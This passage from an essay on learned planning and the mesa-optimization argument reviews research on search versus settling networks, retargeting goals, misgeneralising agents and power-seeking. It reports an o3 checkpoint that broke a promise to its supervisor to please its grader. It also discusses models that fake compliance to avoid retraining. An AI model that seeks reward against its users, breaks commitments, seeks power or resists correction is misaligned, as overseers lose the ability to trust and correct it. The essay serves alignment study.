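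A network may contain a real plan or score that does not control its behaviour. A chess network, for example, can find a winning move and then override it. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. Probes correctly judged whether a proposed answer to a planning problem was valid 66 percent of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50 percent of the time. In 32 percent of all cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The probes had learned from correct labels, which may explain part of their advantage.

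The Sokoban network may contain another score of this kind. It estimates its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does so by counting the active squares in its path channels. That estimate would reflect the length of the plan, but the network doesn't seem to use length to choose between routes. Someone who found the estimate could easily mistake it for the score that decides the plan.

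### Rewriting the goal of a search

If researchers could find a search inside an AI system, they might be able to change what it searches for. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, johnswentworth proposed finding the process that searches for plans and the system's internal concept for a suitable target, such as what its user intends, then rewriting the goal of the search to point to that concept.

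The proposal depends on training producing a retargetable search and on the system's concepts matching human ones well enough. johnswentworth expects researchers would have to express the target in the system's own concepts and repeat the rewriting as training continued. They would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the system's concepts for what people care about might be very fuzzy.

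The most important objection in the discussion of the essay is that most of the work of planning is in generating the plans. A commenter pointed out that a system might compare 10 plans, or even a million, but it cannot consider 10<sup>100</sup>. The plan generator must therefore do most of the selection. If it proposes only plans that suit the old goal, a system given a new goal can only pick the least bad of them.

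Another commenter gave the example of making Stockfish maximise the number of pawns it has instead of trying to win. The search could run with the new goal, but Stockfish's rules for spotting promising moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. johnswentworth replied that general methods can produce rules of thumb for new goals. He added that researchers should rewrite only the outermost goal, so that the system could still set its own subgoals and search for ways to reach them.

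The first critic accepted that a network could have this design but still expected real systems to rely more on knowledge specific to their training. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a network's plan generation is general, which nobody can settle without looking inside the network. Finding the goal could be useful even if rewriting it failed. Another participant suggested that developers could restart training and adjust the training until the network acquired the goal they wanted.

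### Retargeting a network that settles

In a network like the spacetime attractor, the goal is an input pattern, so changing that pattern can redirect the whole plan. The same connections produce the plan for any goal, provided they already include the necessary moves. Someone must also turn the desired outcome into a reward for each place at each future step, which could take most of the effort.

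A network that acts from memory, like those Jensen and colleagues trained, no longer receives the original goal input once it starts to act. An experimenter who intervenes after that point might have to change the plan itself.

A goal is harder to rewrite when it is spread through the weights, as it partly is in the Sokoban network's kernels. The proposal then requires redesigning or retraining much of the network.

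The cheese-seeking network falls between these cases, because changing one representation of the goal left other influences on its behaviour in place. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Edits also became less effective when the target was farther from the usual path to the top right corner.

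### Looking for settling as well as search

A test designed to detect tree search would check for separate candidate plans, a value for each, and a step that selects the highest value. It could miss a network that settles on a plan, especially if the test recorded activity only after the alternative routes had faded. It might also treat overlapping routes as noise, or check for a stored goal in a network that receives its goal as an input.

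A detector that allowed for settling would follow the network's activity over time and check whether parts of a future path come to agree with one another. It would then disturb the activity representing one future step. Jensen and colleagues expect an attractor network to recover from small disturbances and to respond more to a push toward another workable plan than to an equally large push in a random direction. The detector should also check whether connections between successive steps match the moves that are possible in the environment. It should not require the activity to come to rest, because some maze networks end in a repeating cycle of states and perform as well as those that reach a fixed state.

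Networks also settle when they recognise an image or recall a memory, so these signs are not enough to identify planning. To count as planning, the settled pattern must represent future actions or situations, change when the goal changes, and help determine the next action. In a transformer that chooses its action in a single pass, researchers could change how an early layer represents a later step of the plan, then check whether the earlier steps adjust in the layers that follow.

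Researchers would also need to test the detector on networks whose mechanism they already know. Garriga-Alonso began by building small networks with known rewards inside them, but their planning was so easy to find that he came to think the networks were unrealistic. NicholasKees and janus suggest auditing games, in which one group builds or selects a network with a known property and another group tries to discover that property. Such a game could include networks that search, networks that settle and networks that only recall answers, all trained to play equally well on familiar problems.

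## What follows for the argument about mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of a mesa-optimizer to explain how an AI system might behave well throughout training and cause harm afterwards. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training may produce a network that contains an optimizer of its own.
2. That optimizer's objective may differ from the training objective.
3. The network will pursue its own objective competently in situations unlike those in training.
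4. It may therefore do harm that training gave no sign of.

### The four steps without search

A network of stored responses contains no optimizer, because all the selection happened during training. A settling network might contain one, depending on how "optimizer" is defined. Hubinger and colleagues' reasons for expecting search to emerge in varied environments also apply to settling, since a network that has learned one map can use it to reach many goals.

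An objective can go wrong under any of these mechanisms, though in different places. In a search, the fault would lie in the criterion for comparing plans, and in a settling planner, it would lie in whatever signals the reward's location. Jensen and colleagues supplied that information themselves, which left their networks little room to learn a different goal. An agent that learns from reward alone must learn what to treat as a goal, and it might fill in routes to red objects when its designers wanted routes to doors. Stored responses need no represented goal, but they can depend on a feature, such as colour, that happened to accompany success. Which feature an agent will pick up is hard to predict, and researchers lacked a principled account of it, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents from over 100 training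 pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

How competently a network acts in new situations depends much more on the mechanism. Given enough time, a search can handle whatever its model of the world covers. The Sokoban network's routes faded on boards much larger than those it trained on, so a planner of that kind might have the wrong goal and be too weak to reach it. Stored responses fail wherever the situation looks unfamiliar. But a misdirected agent can do harm without being competent at everything, as long as its skills still work after the feature that used to mark the right goal has moved.

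Training cannot distinguish two objectives that favour the same actions in every training situation. This holds whether the network chooses its actions by search, by settling or from stored responses.

### Whether a settling planner qualifies

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search through possible outputs or plans, and an objective explicitly represented within the system. The spacetime attractor comes fairly close to meeting the second requirement, because its reward is a separate input pattern. In the hand-built model, however, that pattern comes from outside, so the objective belongs to whoever supplies it. In a complete agent, another part of the network would have to produce the pattern, which would put the objective inside the system.

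The search requirement looks harder to meet, but a settling network may meet it even though it never lists its alternatives. Gradient descent doesn't list alternatives either, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer. It holds one set of weights and repeatedly changes them to reduce the error. If that is a search through possible weights, it is hard to deny that a network searches when it improves one plan through repeated local changes. One difference is that training computes an overall error, while no unit in a settling network computes a total for the plan.

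On this broad reading, the spacetime attractor would be a mesa-optimizer if training had produced both it and the part that supplies its reward. The room network also improves a whole pattern step by step, but it would not be a mesa-optimizer, because its preference for kitchens with ovens exists only in its connections and nobody could replace that preference without changing its knowledge of rooms.

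### Two claimed mesa-optimizers

Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite its planning process and learned value function, which estimates future reward. More precisely, they compare its path channels to a Q function, which estimates future reward for each action in each situation, because activity from targets and obstacles spreads along the routes and helps decide between them.

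The values in these channels don't match the training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a 13-square route should earn about 0.6 points less than a 7-square route with the same result, but the network chose the longer route when the activity along it was stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as a harmless case of a learned objective departing from the training objective. It could equally be a mistake in pursuing the right objective, since favouring routes that connect quickly takes little computation and usually saves steps. Extra thinking time wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because a network that had already suppressed the short route might stay with the long one in either case.

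It is also doubtful that the network represents its objective separately. In the path channels, the same activity represents both the plan and its score. Other channels mark where the targets are, but the tendency to push boxes onto them is spread through the kernels. In the slide presentation *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report finding "sort of a value function" and still conclude that the network is a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

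The label "mesa-optimizer" fits if it covers any trained network that plans toward a learned goal, but fits poorly if the objective must be readable separately from the plan. This distinction affects the aim stated in the same slides, to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. A researcher would have to infer this network's goal from its kernels.

Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their network with an earlier candidate. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers carry out linear regression on the examples in their input, and therefore optimize within a forward pass. Suppose the input pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, then asks what goes with 4. A model could look for the slope *w* that minimises

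Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *w* *x<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 0.05 × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *w* *x<sub>i</sub>*) *x<sub>i</sub>*. Three rounds give slopes of 1.4, 1.82 and 1.95, which approach the correct value of 2.

This calculation arguably counts as mesa-optimization, since it looks for the value that scores best on a definite measure. Taufeeque and colleagues say only that it "doesn't constitute agentic behavior" and give no argument. Their reason is probably that the slope affects a prediction rather than a series of actions, and that the calculation ignores how the prediction will affect the world. That is a good reason to worry less about it. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't require agency, so it can include harmless curve fitting and exclude some agents that could do damage.

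### A misdirected agent that never searches

Matthew Barnett describes such an agent in *Malign generalization without internal search*. Its program is a loop that classifies the current situation and runs a fixed set of actions for it. Barnett imagines training it to land a spacecraft on the moon, on a pad between two flags. The pad is red throughout training, so the agent learns to look for red ground instead of flags. If the red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50. It has other fixed settings for red ground to the right or directly below. After training, the agent encounters a blue pad and a red crater, and it steers competently into the crater.

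This agent does not compare plans or score them against an objective. Barnett also points out that the agent is not mistaken about where the red ground is, so learning more would not necessarily correct it.

An agent with three rules can't do much, so Barnett extends the example. The same loop could call subroutines that prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. Some of these might search, but the error would still come from the outer loop that selects among them.

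Hubinger replied that this is just optimization with an objective that depends on the situation, which fits his framework. He also thought that an agent needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. Barnett answered that one can invent an objective for anything, even a calculator, and that doing so explains nothing about how it works. He gave the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It would be strange to say that this person maximises the probability of being a doctor on heads and a lawyer on tails.

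Barnett and Hubinger disagreed partly about what inspection tools should look for. Barnett thought a tool built to find a search and its objective would fail on his agent. Hubinger thought a fixed set of cases would be easy to read, and was more concerned about objectives that change through the agent's own optimization. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics instead of searching. He added that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing.

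Barnett is right that the faulty goal and the capable search can be in different places. Someone who inspected only the route-finder would find nothing wrong, because it correctly computes the way to Paris. A settling planner could fail in the same way if one part of the network identified the goal and another filled in the route. But his extended example doesn't show that an agent could be highly capable without search, because some of the agent's subroutines may search.

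One response is to keep the term and change its meaning. In the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, a commenter suggests counting a network as a mesa-optimizer if we can interpret it as having goals, whether or not it searches. This would include the lunar lander, but since a three-rule lander and a planner could both qualify, the label would be much less useful for predicting how a network will behave in new situations.

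### Foreseeing that power would help

Carlsmith thinks the argument that AI agents would seek power makes most sense if they simulate the consequences of their actions. An agent that does this can notice that money, access or control would help it reach its goal, and then seek them. He imagines a series of models that never seek power, followed by one whose simulations are sophisticated enough to show that power would be useful. He accepts that training could also instil habits that happen to favour power, but finds this version less convincing.

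His argument requires planning but no explicit search procedure. In the earlier example of three places in a row, the spacetime attractor planned to go to place 2 only because place 2 led to the reward at place 3. If place 2 stood for controlling a company's payment system, the network would plan to take control of that system without valuing control for its own sake.

A search with a flexible model of the world might find a route to power that nobody had anticipated. A pattern-completing network could pursue power only if it already had a unit representing the relevant kind of control and connections linking that unit to that control's consequences. It would do so only where its training had favoured similar actions.

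An agent may also notice that power would help and still not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, if reaching the goal adds 2 to a plan's total and taking control of the payment system subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the planner does better to stay where it is.

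Thorstad says the argument works only if the agent's values are badly wrong, not just slightly off. He doubts this is likely in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This answer is weak evidence about what a model would do, because a model can represent what people want without acting on it.

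### Which objectives training by reward instils

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is an example of that gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish a coding task. In a transcript the researchers selected, a late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would fail an unfinished task, and it broke the promise.

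Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model behaves just like one that serves its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, they trained copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty, and another learned the same with these preferences swapped.

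| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The researchers also instilled opposing beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law. The versions' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

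These results bear more on the objective than on the mechanism. Training could not have stored a rule to use single quotation marks because the grader rewards them, since the model was told this only afterwards. Training seems to have instilled a more general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards, which makes the model partly retargetable. But choosing a quotation mark takes no planning, and the experiment doesn't test for search. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internals of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

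In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it counts against the view that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking.

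Researchers have begun to ask what in training makes such tendencies spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They want to use these measurements to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about why traits spread.

A separate toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how training on more varied environments could favour reward-seeking. Let *p* be the probability that a model reasons about reward when it attempts a task, *s* its average reward when it does, and *l* its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. Its expected reward is

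*p* *s* + (1 − *p*) *l*.

If *p* and *l* are equally easy to change on a log-odds scale, training pushes *p* upward in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*), and *l* in proportion to (1 − *p*) *l* (1 − *l*). Suppose *p* is 0.01, *s* is 0.6 and *l* is 0.4. In a single environment, the push on the specific skill (*l*) is 120 times as strong as the push on reward-seeking (*p*), so the model will probably learn the task before reward-seeking becomes common. With 100 environments, the ratio falls to 1.2 if reward-seeking transfers fully between them and the specific skills don't transfer at all.

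The result of training depends on which behaviours carry over between environments. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training may strengthen honest problem-solving as well as reward-seeking. In the extreme case, a model could memorise good actions for every training environment and never represent reward. Training can also only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found in a simple simulation that a trait correlated with reward spreads even if the reward function doesn't include it, but not if the trait never appears in the model's behaviour.

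### Which parts need search

A model might please its grader only to protect some other goal from being trained away. This requires planning, because the model has to anticipate how its present behaviour will affect its later training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to doubt that such a model would last. The model would need extra reasoning about when to stop pleasing the grader. If training never used that reasoning, the reasoning might fade and leave a model that simply seeks reward.

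| Part of the argument | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The network follows the wrong goal in new situations | Neither search nor planning |
| Training doesn't reveal the wrong goal | Neither search nor planning |
| The network seeks power because it foresees the benefits | Planning of any kind |
| The network behaves well to avoid being retrained | Planning of any kind |
| The network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition | Search, or settling on a broad reading, plus a represented objective |
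| The network compares separate plans using a score that someone could read or replace | Search |

The table leaves out how much harm a network could do, which depends on the range of situations it can handle competently. Search could extend that range by assembling plans from steps that never occurred together in training. But this requires the search to control the network's behavior, and the chess network sometimes represented a winning move and then overrode it.
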